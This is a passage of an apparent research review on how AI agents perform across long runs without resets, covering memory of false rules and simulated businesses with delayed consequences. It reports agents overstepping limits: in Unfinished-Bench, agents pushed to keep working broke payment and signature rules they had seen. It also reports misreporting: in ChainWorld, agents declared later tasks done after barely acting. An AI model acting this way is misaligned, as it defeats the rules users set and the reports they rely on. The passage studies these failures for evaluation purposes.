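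With a 32,000-token window on GAIA2, the harness had to summarise earlier and more often, and scores on separate tasks fell by 2 to 12 points. Two of the models also wrote more text in the long sessions than in separate sessions, because they had to work out again what the summaries had dropped. Opus 4.6 still benefited from its earlier tasks under this limit, scoring 88.4% on the Search tasks in sequence and 82.8% separately.

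Three effects seem to compete here. A long history makes models less accurate, a summary loses details, and familiarity with earlier tasks saves work but also makes agents check less. Changing the window size shifts the balance between these effects but doesn't remove any of them. Froger and colleagues didn't measure how much each one contributes.

### Training without resets

Developers usually train agents on separate tasks, so an agent may never have been trained with a long, messy history. Froger and colleagues tested whether such training helps, using Muse Glimmer-30B, a much smaller model. Without resets, its score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 45.8% to 25.6%.

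Their method, *sequential reinforcement learning*, starts from a saved session of about 100,000 tokens, in which the agent had failed roughly three quarters of its tasks. The agent then does six more tasks without a reset. If *rᵢ* is the agent's result on task *i*, its reward for each of the first five tasks is

Rᵢ = 0.85 rᵢ + 0.15 × (average of r for the later tasks),

and for the sixth it is just *r₆*. The second term rewards the agent for leaving its files and notes in a state that helps later.

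The training tasks were all GAIA2-style, but the effect carried over to coding. After sequential training, the model scored 42.0% on SWE-bench Pro in long sessions and 48.0% in separate ones. After ordinary training on the same training tasks, it scored 24.4% in long sessions. The sequentially trained model also ran more rounds of testing per task, 2.7 compared with about 1.1.

Most of the improvement came from training with a long history rather than from training on consecutive tasks. A version trained on single tasks, each after the same kind of saved session, reached 41.3%. Training on six tasks in a row mainly reduced the resources the agent used, and the gain from rewarding later results was within the margin of error. The experiment covers only one small model, but it suggests that much of the performance lost without resets comes from how agents are trained, and that developers can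 reduce this loss.

### Longer tasks and short chains

Removing the reset also makes a run longer, and length causes failures of its own. Wang and colleagues lengthened tasks in their benchmark, HORIZON, either by inserting necessary steps, such as a permission check before changing a file, or by joining several tasks into one. Success dropped abruptly on the lengthened tasks, although each started from a clean state. The paper defines a task's length as the smallest number of useful actions that would complete it (eight for finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200), so an agent's detours don't count.

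Researchers collected more than 3,100 agent runs and had a language model sort the failures into seven kinds. About 72.5% were misread instructions, unnoticed changes in the environment, bad plans, or earlier mistakes that the agent built on. The other 27.5% were false assumptions, information that no longer fitted into memory, and forgotten constraints. In one example of a forgotten constraint, a user tells an agent never to touch the payments section of a database, and much later the agent proposes deleting an index there. On 40 sample failures, the model's labels agreed well with a human's (a kappa of 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), although two human experts agreed less with each other (0.61).

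Wang and colleagues conclude that stronger models alone probably won't solve these problems, and that agents need better planning and memory systems. Their labels only weakly support this, because they describe what went wrong with models from 2025, and we can't tell from them which of those mistakes a stronger model would avoid.

*SWE-EVO* (2025) suggests how much task size alone can lower scores. Each of its tasks covers a whole new release of a program instead of a single issue, and each starts from the official code. GPT-5.2 solved 72.8% of SWE-bench Verified but only 22.9% of the SWE-EVO tasks. So if a study makes tasks bigger and also removes the reset, it can't attribute the whole drop to persistence.

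*ChainWorld* (Siu, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) combines tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop work, into 347 chains of two to four tasks and keeps the original graders. The best model, GPT-5.5, completed 31% of the chains when it received the tasks one at a time, and succeeded at 63% of the individual tasks within them. If it had failed each task independently at that rate, it would have completed about 27% of the chains (the average of 0.63², 0.63³ and 0.63⁴). The low completion rate is therefore not evidence that one error led to another. The paper also has no score for the same tasks done separately, only OpenAI's published result for OSWorld as a whole.

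When the agent received a chain's tasks one at a time, 15% of failures came from it taking at most one action on later tasks and then declaring them done. That share was only 1% when the agent received all the tasks in one prompt. Like the shorter runs in *No Reset*, this difference suggests that agents put in less effort as a session goes on, although each model attempted each chain only once per format.

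### Agents that build on their own code

In *No Reset*, the evaluator restored the official code before every SWE-bench Pro issue, but several other groups kept the agent's own code from one task to the next. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of seven open-source projects into 98 "milestones", each a coherent piece of new functionality. The agent implements them in an order that respects their dependencies, always building on its own earlier work. Models that scored over 80% on separate milestones scored at most 38% in the continuous runs. On scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

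The score combines two quantities. Recall *R* is the share of the tests for new functions that the agent gets to pass. Precision *P* compares repairs with damage:

P = (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1), and Score = 2PR / (P + R).

An average milestone has about 17 tests for new functions and 6,200 for existing ones. An agent that passes all 17 new tests but breaks 100 old ones scores 26%, although more than 98% of the old tests still pass. An agent that scores 38% can therefore still produce software that mostly works, but it breaks things faster than a maintainer would accept.

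Deng and colleagues also tracked individual tests from when an agent broke them until it fixed them or the run ended. In the later milestones, failures carried over from the agent's earlier work increasingly outweighed new ones. The agents kept adding new functions at a fairly steady rate, but they didn't keep the old ones working. This is direct evidence that errors spread, which a benchmark with resets can't provide.

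The size of the drop, from 80% to 38%, is harder to interpret because it mixes several effects. In the separate runs the agent starts each milestone from the official code, while in the continuous runs it starts from its own, which may contain errors but may also just be organised differently. Sobal, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *StaminaBench* that small differences between two correct programs add up until tests written for one no longer fit the other. The agent in the continuous runs also has a long conversation history.

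Other benchmarks differ in what they carry over from one task to the next. *SWE-Chain* (Lam, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has agents upgrade nine Python packages through 155 releases. The agent's code carries over, but each release begins with a new conversation, so earlier mistakes can do harm only through the code. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 60.8% of the tests for new behaviour. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) specifies only what the program must do, so the agent chooses the design and must build its later work on it. In *SWE-CI* (2026), the agent's work also affects its next assignment, which the evaluator derives from the gap between the agent's current code and the target.

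In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how agents handle inherited errors. They had one agent attempt a task and kept only the attempts that it submitted as finished but that failed the hidden tests. They then gave this code to a second agent with the original request and no warning. For a fair comparison, the second agent also did the same task from clean code. On a set of programming tasks, five recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, scored between 20.6 and 53.5 points lower when they started from the faulty code, and the ranking of the models reversed.

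The median faulty attempt passed 98.4% of the hidden tests. Yet in 59% to 88% of the failed runs, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the start, even though the agents could pass most of those tests when they started from nothing. The agents used the existing work to decide what remained to be done and didn't check it against the request, which Li and colleagues call *acceptance bias*. The cause of the loss is much clearer here than in a continuous run, but the experiment covers only another agent's failed work, so it probably overstates what an agent loses by building on its own average output.

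Whether an agent recovers depends heavily on the feedback it gets. In *StaminaBench*, an agent writes a small web server and then receives up to 100 rounds of change requests. The run ends at the first round it can't get right. Without test results, the best of seven open models, GLM-5, lasted 6.2 rounds on average. With detailed error messages and two retries per round, it lasted 57 rounds in one harness but only 15 in another. With two retries and only a notice that the tests had failed, it lasted about 11 rounds in the better harness.

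In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 12 models develop programs in a persistent workspace while a user added or clarified requirements. The best model completed 72.1% of the tasks. Across all models, agents recovered from only 15.4% of failed stages within two corrective revisions, even though the feedback identified the requirements they had missed. Businesses often get much vaguer feedback, such as a fall in sales with no stated reason.

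### "Persistence" as a push to keep going

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "persistence" differently, to mean instructions to finish the job and up to six automatic reminders if the agent stops early. It contains 97 office scenarios in which the agent can reach the goal only by breaking a rule. For example, a payment needs two signatures but has only one, and nobody is available to give the second.

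Across 12 open models, the push to continue raised violations from 32.2% to 43.6% of runs when the rule was in a company document, and from 4.7% to 8.5% when the user had stated it. In 98.3% of the runs where an agent was pushed and broke a rule in a document, the agent had seen the rule on screen before it first used a work tool. Half of the additional violations happened before any reminder, so the initial instructions were enough to cause that half.

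Every scenario starts afresh, so this experiment doesn't test whether earlier actions cause later failures. It is still relevant because an agent that runs a business for months needs something to keep it working, and this can cause violations that shorter tests with less pressure to continue miss. Lee and colleagues tested only open models. When the rule was in a document and the models were pushed to continue, they broke it in 1% to 90% of runs, depending on the model.

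### What a failure costs in these tests

How many failures a reset hides depends on the model and on what carries over from one task to the next. When Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ran unrelated tasks without a reset, their average performance dropped so little that the ordinary score still reflects it fairly well. The ordinary score is a poor guide for DeepSeek v4 Pro and for any agent that has to build on faulty work.

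None of these experiments has a resource that the agent can earn, lose and permanently run out of. In *No Reset*, an agent that fails a task loses a mark and moves on to the next task. *StaminaBench* ends a run after a failure, but only because the evaluator set that rule. The one-prompt version of *ChainWorld* comes closest to depletion, because all the tasks in a chain share one step limit, set at 75 times the number of tasks. Steps wasted on the first task are unavailable for later ones, and in 8% of the failures the agent kept working on the first task and barely started the others.

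No agent in these tests could go bankrupt, so the small average losses are limited evidence of how agents would run a business. GPT-5.4 kept its average score on the coding tasks, but the number of tasks it solved in all its runs fell. Extra successes and failures cancel out in a benchmark average, but in a business with little cash, the failures may cause bankruptcy before successes can offset them, as in gambler's ruin.

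## Experiments on false rules that agents write into memory

The contacts script that stopped at 130 could do harm in later tasks because the agent had saved it. Agents also save conclusions, such as "supplier A is unreliable" or "this tool doesn't work". A conclusion drawn from bad luck or a misreading is a false rule, and the agent may then avoid the actions that would show it to be false.

### How a bad start becomes a lasting rule

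Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, describe the loop with the example of an online service that an agent calls:

1. The service times out several times because it is temporarily limiting requests.
2. The agent writes in its memory that the service has failed.
3. In later sessions the agent reads this note and avoids the service.
4. Because it no longer calls the service, it never sees it working, and the note stays.

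Such a loop does more harm the longer it runs. Suppose option A succeeds 70% of the time and option B 50%. An agent starts with A, but if its first two tries both fail, it writes "A doesn't work" and uses B from then on. The chance of this is 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. Each use of B then loses an average of 0.2 successes, so over 1,000 decisions this agent succeeds about 500 times, while an agent that stays with A succeeds about 700 times.

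After the second decision, the agent sees nothing that reveals its mistake, because it never tries A again and B yields a payoff half the time. A test that resets the memory after two decisions can't measure the loss, because the agent writes the rule only after the second decision. Even a long test can hide the loss if it reports an average. If 9% of agents lose 200 payoffs each, the mean loss is only 18.

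The 9% figure also depends on agents judging A only on its first two tries. An agent that drops A after any two failures in a row will do so after about 14 tries on average, and over 99.9% of such agents will drop it within 100 tries. In a two-decision test, both kinds of agent behave identically.

The agent could check the rule while losing little by trying A ten more times. There is an 85% chance that at least six of those tries would pay off. If A paid off only 30% of the time, the agent would lose about two payoffs on average over the ten tries.

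The organisation theorists Jerker Denrell and James March described this pattern in 2001 and called it the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will avoid cold ones too. The effect is one-sided because an agent keeps choosing options it overrates, and so discovers the error, but stops choosing options it underrates before it can discover that they are better than it thought.

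Language models also settle on one option too early in simple repeated choices with uncertain payoffs. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports that small, incidental differences led to stable preferences that new evidence did little to change.

### Lessons written after a chance failure

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) measured the first part of the loop, from a chance failure to a worse decision. It used 256 invented scenarios, each with a recurring job, such as sending invoices, and two tools that could do it. A log of each tool's last 180 to 365 runs showed that the better tool succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%. The tools cost the same, and the gap was too wide for one more result to change which tool had the higher success rate.

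In the main condition, a scripted agent used the better tool, which failed by chance. A model read the record of this run and wrote a lesson, following the instructions of ReasoningBank, a published memory system for agents. A fresh session of the same model then received the full log, the result of the last run and one note, and chose a tool for the next run. The note was either the lesson or an irrelevant fact about the job. Nakayashiki posted the analysis plan publicly before running the experiment, which covered 11 models and produced 90,084 answers across all its variations.

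The models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time with the lesson, compared with 0.4% with the irrelevant note. Both groups saw the same log and the same failure, so the lesson caused the difference. However, it had this effect only when the models also learned that the last run had failed. When they read the same lesson but learned that the run had succeeded, they chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time.

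Not all of these choices were clear mistakes. In half of the scenarios, models could read in the log that failures were independent one-off events, and the effect was 4.2 percentage points. The effect was 18.1 points in the other half, where a model could reasonably suspect that a tool that had just failed was still broken.

Nakayashiki also tried two changes to the instructions for writing lessons. One added a reminder to judge the decision by what the agent knew at the time. The other used the same instructions after successes as after failures and let the model write that nothing needed to change. The table shows the percentage of the time that models chose the worse tool after the better one failed by chance, for the six models with a clear effect and for all 11 together.

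| Model | Ordinary lesson | Lesson with reminder | Lesson from common instructions | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1 | 33.1 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7 | 16.0 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9 | 18.4 | 15.2 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5 | 10.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5 | 2.0 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| All 11 models | 11.6 | 7.5 | 3.1 | 0.4 |

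Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool with either the ordinary lesson or the irrelevant note. In one of its lessons, Opus 5.5 wrote that a single failure "does not show the selection was wrong". The common instructions helped most models greatly but hardly helped Mistral Large 4, so better instructions can't be relied on to help every model.

Some of the weaker lessons contained no obvious falsehood. In three examples that Nakayashiki printed, the lesson was to switch to the other tool after an error *within* a run, but in the next session the agent applied it to its first choice in a new run. Models could also follow a bad lesson even if they resisted a bad order. Kimi K3 never obeyed a planted note with an unexplained instruction to use the worse tool.

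Lucky successes had almost no effect. When the worse tool had happened to succeed, the models chose it again 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note. But each trial ended after one decision, so the experiment can't show whether a model that abandons the better tool ever goes back to it.

### Notes that survive contrary evidence

In the example of the online service, the agent never sees the evidence against its note. But a false note can survive even when the evidence is in front of the agent. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) reports cases of this in old logs of Reflexion, a 2023 method in which an agent that fails a task writes a short reflection on what went wrong and reads it before trying again. The evaluator resets the environment before each new attempt at the task but keeps the reflections.

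The logs are from GPT-3.5 playing ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. It needed at least one reflection in 50 of the 134 environments. In 16 of those 50, its memory had "frozen", meaning that at least half of the later reflections were near-copies of earlier ones. None of the 121 reflections from these 16 environments named the object that the task was about.

In one of the frozen environments, the agent had to put a cool mug in the coffee machine. All 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave, although the correct instructions appeared at the start of every attempt. Dixit and colleagues call this *memory confabulation*, by analogy with people who mistake something they imagined for something they saw.

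Tasks with frozen reflections took 7.6 attempts on average, compared with 1.5 for the others. The reflections may not have caused this difference, since a hard task could lead to both more attempts and worse reflections. Dixit and colleagues therefore reran the 16 tasks, wiping the memory before each attempt. The agent solved two of them on the first attempt, after needing seven and eight attempts with its reflections. It failed the other 14 even without memory.

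So there is causal evidence of harm in only two tasks, and the figures reported for them don't quite agree. Dixit and colleagues list seven and eight attempts for these two, but also state that the standard method solved none of the 16 tasks within ten attempts.

Naming the wrong object may be mainly a weakness of older models. GPT-4o-mini named the right object in all 142 of its reflections but still solved only two of the 16 tasks. It also made new mistakes, such as submitting the text of its plan as a game command.

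Vague feedback probably contributes to false reflections. In ALFWorld, the agent learns that it has failed but has to guess why. Dixit and colleagues wrote a small program that found the failed actions by looking for the game's reply "Nothing happens" and showed them to the agent before it reflected. After this change, 86% of reflections named the right object. But the agent solved three of the 16 tasks, only one more than with no memory, so most of the failures had other causes.

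Errors can persist in the same way when an agent keeps a summary in place of its full history. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong et al., 2026) describes one run in which a model rewrote its memory at every step. The memory placed the agent in the bathroom and recorded an unknown substance in a metal pot. The agent then observed that it was in the kitchen and that the pot was empty. The next version of the memory corrected the room but kept the substance, which remained through several more rewrites, and the mistake about the room later came back. Choi and colleagues picked this run after the fact, so it does not show how common the problem is.

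### Errors that may return after deletion

Deleting a false rule may not stop an agent from relearning it. Suppose an agent has written a note never to order from supplier A, and its owner discovers the mistake and deletes the note. The purchase records still contain only orders from supplier B. When the agent next reviews them to see what has succeeded, it may again conclude that it should buy from B.

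*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) uses the term *error reproduction* for how a false rule leads to new ones. The rule shapes the agent's actions, the actions go into its records, and the agent derives a new rule with the same error from those records. This can happen even if the agent never sees the old rule again.

The evidence that agents do this is only correlational. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou flagged a stored rule as harmful if agents did at least five percentage points worse on tasks where they retrieved it than on tasks where they didn't. They then identified newer rules that came from runs where the agent had read a flagged rule. In most of the six combinations of model and benchmark, these newer rules were more likely to be flagged too, and the largest gap was 55 points.

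An agent may retrieve certain rules mainly on hard tasks, which would make both the old rules and their successors look harmful. The researchers don't report the group sizes and haven't checked the totals against the original logs. To show causation, they would need to give a false rule to a random half of the agents, let them work, delete the rule, and compare the rules the two halves write afterwards.

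The same paper includes an experiment that varied the rules directly but measured only their immediate effect. GPT-5.5 wrote a correct and an incorrect version of each rule for AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps. Qwen3-Coder-Next then attempted the same 30 tasks under each condition, solving 12 (40%) with the correct rules, seven (23%) with no rules and six (20%) with the incorrect rules. Correct rules clearly seem useful here, but the model solved only one fewer task with incorrect rules than with none, which could easily be chance.

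### Editing one belief at a time

*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) provides better causal evidence. The researchers left 13 agents, which they call Eko, on a simulated island for 30 hours each, with encouragement to be curious but no task. Each agent was a copy of Claude Opus 4.7 that controlled a body and could carry, stack and throw blocks. Every hour the researchers reset the island and the conversation but kept the agent's files, so a belief could survive a reset only if the agent had written it down.

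Afterwards, the agents and 13 newcomers with empty memories had an hour for each of four tasks. The notes mostly helped. Experienced agents got an average of 10.3 objects onto the Spire, the island's highest point, while newcomers averaged 3.5. Eight of the 13 experienced agents built more than two five-block towers, compared with two of the newcomers. But when the goal was a single tower as tall as possible, the groups did about equally well, and two experienced agents built towers of only four blocks, shorter than any newcomer's.

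Agent 7, one of the weakest builders, had written in its notes that the command for placing blocks couldn't stack them reliably and that it should throw them instead. This was false. Cloos and colleagues deleted every mention of the belief, then ran the edited and original agents five times each. The edited agent built significantly taller towers. Since the two differed only in these notes, the false belief was holding the agent back. Because the researchers chose an agent that was doing badly, we can't infer from this result how many agents hold such a belief.

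They edited true beliefs in the same way. Agent 2 had discovered that throwing the island's rock hard creates new blocks. Without its notes on this, it averaged two five-block towers instead of six, and its scores on the other three tasks stayed the same.

Agent 1 knew that a block flies higher if thrown during a jump. Without that knowledge, it took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to throw a block onto the Spire, but it got more objects up there when the goal was to collect as many as possible. It had probably gone back to carrying them, which is slower but more reliable. A true rule can also lower an agent's score if the agent applies it to the wrong task.

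Some agents corrected their own false beliefs. Agent 9 had recorded as fact that the rock couldn't be placed, but it later tried again at a greater height, succeeded, and used the rock as the base of a stack from which it jumped to the Spire. Agent 12 never recorded how to jump onto platforms and never stood on one in its 30 hours or in the tests. The missing note may explain this failure, but nobody tested this by adding the technique to the agent's notes.

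### Discarding, weighing and testing rules

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou propose that agents keep records of past tasks but no rules. For each new task, their system retrieves similar records and either shows them to the agent directly or draws advice from them and discards it afterwards. They tested the system with three models on ALFWorld, WebShop (the simulated shopping site) and ScienceWorld, a text game about simple experiments.

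The system succeeded on 59.9% of tasks, compared with 53.5% for agents that stored only records, 49.0% for agents that stored only rules, and about 41% for an ordinary agent without memory. Stored rules therefore helped on average, but they sometimes did serious harm. With the Llama-4-Scout model, a rule-storing method called ExpeL lowered success on ALFWorld from 29.3% to 7.2%.

The cleanest comparison changes only whether the system stores or discards its advice. Discarding it raised success by 3.3 to 28 percentage points in all four combinations of model and benchmark. This is causal evidence against storing advice in these systems, but the harmful advice may have been true and irrelevant to the next task. Discarding advice also leaves the records unchanged, so an agent that has only ever bought from supplier B can draw the same wrong conclusion from them each time.

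Screening rules before storing them had mixed results. When GPT-5.5 assessed each new rule first, the success rate on WebShop with a rule-only memory rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the screened rules to the system that discards its advice lowered that system's success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%.

Liao and colleagues keep the rules but also record how doubtful they are. For the service that times out, their system can store both "it has failed" and "it is limiting requests", each with a confidence score. If a new observation supports a conclusion with strength *d*, the score rises from *p* to

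p′ = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d),

up to a maximum of 0.99. If an observation supports a rival conclusion instead, the score drops to 0.25.

On ALFWorld, a Qwen3-Next model succeeded on about 60% of tasks with this memory, 29% with a version that stored single conclusions, and 22% with no memory. Five of the six older memory systems tested also did better than no memory. When Liao and colleagues planted false memories, their system corrected nearly twice as many as the single-conclusion version.

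One weakness of the formula is that it treats each observation as separate evidence, so three time-outs of strength 0.7 during one outage would raise the score for "it has failed" to 0.97. Liao and colleagues describe the scores as a way to rank conclusions, not as calibrated probabilities. Recording doubt also can't supply missing evidence. In the test with planted memories, the system received new observations to learn from, whereas an agent that avoids a service has to decide to try it again to get them.

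*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes the agent seek such evidence. The system writes each rule as a prediction that an action will have a certain result under certain conditions. A new rule can prompt an experiment, but it can't guide ordinary decisions until independent tests in separate episodes have supported it. If the agent succeeds because it followed a rule, that success doesn't count as further support. The system narrows or withdraws a rule when it meets counterexamples.

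One ALFWorld task was to cool a mug and put it in a cabinet. Without learned rules, the agent tried to cool the mug at the kitchen counter, which did nothing, and it was still stuck when it reached the limit of 50 decisions. With a rule it had already tested on other objects, it went to the fridge first and finished in ten decisions. Across 134 tasks, the success rate rose from 42.5% to 66.4% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 44.8% to 76.1% with GPT-5.4. The comparison system used no learned rules, so these gains reflect the whole method and don't show how much testing the rules contributed.

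A second experiment comes closer to isolating it. In MiniGrid, a simple grid game, the researchers changed which key opened a door after 20 of 40 episodes without telling the agent, so a rule that had been true became false. EvoBelief with Haiku 4.5 went from solving 62% of episodes before the change to 95% after it in one of the two hardest versions, and from 78% to 82% in the other. The system without learned rules solved almost none. When the researchers switched off EvoBelief's deliberate experiments, it did no better than that system, because its crucial rules never gained independent support.

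These experiments use some of the agent's moves in an episode, but the next episode starts with a full allowance. A shop, by contrast, has to pay for a real order to retest a supplier. A false rule can also make that test harder to afford. One agent's simulated shop shrank under such a rule, and a smaller shop has less money to spend on testing whether the rule is wrong.

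## Experiments on delayed feedback and resources that run out

A shop's records can mislead an agent even if the agent never writes down a false rule. When a shelf is empty, customers who want the product leave without buying it, and the sales log doesn't record their demand. An agent that relies on the log may conclude that nobody wanted the product and order even less of it.

Suppose customers want either 60 or 100 boxes of strawberries a day, with equal probability, and unsold boxes spoil overnight. The agent starts with 80 boxes a day, which is the average demand, and then keeps adjusting its stock to its average recorded sales. If it stocks *S* boxes, it sells 60 on a slow day and *S* on a busy one, so

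average sales = (60 + S) / 2.

The stock falls from 80 to 70, 65 and 62.5, and approaches 60. By then the shop sells out every day, and recorded sales are steady at 60. Every order is consistent with those records, so a grader who checked the orders one at a time would find nothing wrong.

The agent can escape if it also knows how long the shelf was empty. If a shop opens for 16 hours and a product is missing for *h* of them, a rough estimate is

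demand = sales × 16 / (16 − h).

If nine kilograms sold on a day when the shelf was empty for eight hours, demand was probably about 18 kilograms. This estimate assumes steady demand through the day, and it fails if the shelf was empty all day.

### The same business with and without delayed consequences

Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) built this trap into SMB Bench, a simulated fruit and vegetable wholesaler described in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*. For 90 days, the agent buys 18 to 20 perishable products to sell to walk-in shoppers and six regular accounts, such as restaurants. Each morning starts a new conversation, but stock, cash, customers and the agent's notebook carry over. The agent can search the business's records, compare suppliers' offers and place orders.

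The agent can also switch on "cover" for an account. If stock then falls short, the simulator buys the missing goods at a local market for about 2.5 times the wholesale price. Cover keeps the customer supplied, but it uses cash that the agent needs for its next orders. The grade depends only on how much the value of the business has changed after 90 days.

Each of six businesses comes in three versions:

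- In a *normal* quarter, a short delivery costs a 5% fee and has no later effect.
- In a *customer-loss* quarter, accounts that receive short deliveries order less in the following weeks. Three weeks of deliveries that are 10% short cost two thirds of the volume.
- In a *supplier-shock* quarter, customers react in the same way, and from day 21 the cheapest supplier also delivers late and cancels more often.

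On the first day, the agent sees the same things in all three versions. It can tell which version it is in only from what happens after it makes decisions.

Bansal and colleagues ran 16 models three times on each of the 18 tasks and scored 859 runs. For comparison, they wrote a fixed buying rule that keeps no notes. It orders enough from the cheapest supplier to meet recent demand, corrected for empty shelves, plus a small buffer. Only three models earned more than this rule on average, and none beat a scripted expert that covers every account from the first day. The table shows the average profit per quarter for the rule and seven of the models.

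| Buyer | Normal quarters | Customer-loss and supplier-shock quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed buying rule | $10,051 | $4,592 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10,145 | $6,551 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $9,346 | $6,881 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $12,545 | $4,640 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $10,331 | $2,941 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,401 | −$3,340 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $7,745 | −$8,426 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −$117 | −$12,942 |

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 finished within $750 of each other in normal quarters but almost $10,000 apart in the others. They would have scored about the same on a test without delayed consequences.

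The versions have the same length and the same start, so length alone can't explain the gap. But no version makes customers cut their orders the next morning, so the experiment can't separate the harm caused by the delay from the harm caused by losing customers. It doesn't isolate the effect of depletion either, because cash is limited in every version. Bansal and colleagues also kept only mechanisms that would noticeably hurt an inattentive buyer. They dropped several others, including a fall in outside demand, so we can't infer from the results how common such harmful mechanisms are in real businesses.

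### Noticing a problem and acting on it

An agent in this position may not notice the problem, or it may notice it and carry on as before. Bansal and colleagues looked for both failures in the notes and reasoning of nine models.

The agents often noticed empty shelves but didn't act. In 136 cases, an agent wrote down a demand forecast for a product, and in 107 of them it stocked less than 60% of the forecast. GPT-6 Astra recorded that broccoli had been sold out for seven days in a row and planned "a modest increase", but broccoli ran out again on nine of the next ten days.

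The researchers tested whether buying less than the forecast was sensible caution with food that spoils by replaying episodes in the simulator, which can restore any morning exactly. They found 50 cases in which GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol had written, after a week with many empty shelves, that it should stock more. The models had raised their orders in only eight of these. When the researchers replayed the episodes with the orders the notes called for, the business gained between 1.3% and 2.7% of sales, a large gain when a competent buyer's net margin is about 3%. The replays cover only two models and one kind of note, but they show that these agents lost money by not following their own notes.

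With lost customers, failing to notice seems more common. Customers reacted to short deliveries in 323 of the nine models' runs. In 69 of these (21.4%), the agent wrote that orders were falling because of its own short deliveries. It also protected all six accounts within three days of the note in only 12 runs (3.7%). Grok 4.7 identified this cause in 26 runs but never acted on it in time.

Some of the other agents had nothing to notice, because they had switched on cover early. By day 14, Gemini 4 Argon covered all of its account orders and GPT-6 Astra covered 93.5%. But even without all 72 runs by these two models, the agents in at least 182 of the remaining 251 runs never wrote down a link between short deliveries and falling orders. An agent may also have understood the link without writing it down. Most companies release only summaries of their models' reasoning. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1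 Sol had noted why they held back orders in 91 decisions, but the reason was missing from the summaries every time.

In two runs, a comparison group made the difference between a good diagnosis and a bad one. Grok 4.7 waited for evidence. After eight days it wrote that it had none that short deliveries reduced later orders, and it left cover off. It reached the same conclusion in the normal and customer-loss versions of the business, but the conclusion was true only in the normal one. In the customer-loss version, the unprotected accounts shrank to between 11% and 20% of their normal volume, and Grok's notes still listed the question as open on the last day. Gemini 4 Argon, in one run, covered two accounts on day 2 and left four exposed, which gave it a comparison group. On day 10 it compared the two groups, found that the exposed accounts had roughly halved their orders, and covered them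 that morning.

Such cases were too rare to show up in the averages. If agents learn from lost customers, they should extend cover more over time in customer-loss quarters than in normal ones. None of the nine models did so by a statistically clear margin between day 14 and day 88. Claude Fable 5.1 extended its cover by 13 percentage points in customer-loss quarters, but by 26 points in normal quarters, when it had less reason to.

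### Training from the middle of a run

Bansal and colleagues first trained agents on single decisions, rewarding them for restocking onions well on individual mornings. Scores on these decisions rose, but profit over the full 90 days fell. The decisions affect one another because products share delivery trucks with minimum loads, one day's surplus becomes waste the next, and every purchase draws on the same cash. The drop in profit despite better scores is direct evidence for a central worry about benchmarks with resets, that agents can improve at separate decisions while getting worse at running a business.

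Copying successful buyers didn't work either. The researchers trained an open model on 65,235 recorded actions from the most profitable runs and had it continue 24 old runs from day 60. It stopped early in 17 of them, mostly because of malformed commands, and never beat the original buyer. The recordings left out the original buyers' private reasoning, which may explain the failure.

In the method they settled on, they restored an old run to a morning between day 60 and day 85 and let Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, finish the quarter four times. Each attempt earned a reward of 1 if it ended with more profit than the original run and 0 otherwise. The model therefore practised in situations that imperfect buyers had created, and its reward reflected the effects of its decisions through the end of the quarter.

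They then compared the trained and untrained models for 12 quarters each on a business that neither had seen, with identical instructions. Both models recognised the effect of empty shelves about equally often (85.6% and 84.7%), but the untrained model switched cover off again 5.8 times per quarter, compared with once for the trained model. So the training seems to have made the model act more steadily on what it knew, while hardly changing how much it noticed.

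The financial benefit is uncertain. The trained model lost $4,495 per quarter and the untrained one $5,984, a difference of $1,489 with a standard error of $1,133. Quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from three to one, but with so few runs this could be chance.

The trained model's remaining losses show how an agent can run out of a resource while following a reasonable policy. It kept its customers covered but held less than a day's stock, although deliveries took 1.3 days on average. It therefore spent $11,868 per quarter at the expensive local market, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra. It could have bought about 90% of these goods, by amount spent, from a wholesaler on credit. In five of the 12 quarters, it had so little money left that the simulator skipped some cover purchases. In the worst quarter, the agent discovered on day 83 that its cover purchases on days 80 and 81 had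 not gone through.

### Balances that persist

SMB Bench limits cash in every run, so it can't show how the limit affects an agent. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *Same Method, Different Task*, came closer by comparing a balance that persists with payoffs that the instructions only describe. They ran 540 agents in groups of four, with 180 agents each from Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and Amazon Nova Pro. In each of eight periods, an agent could request up to 36 units of material from a shared store.

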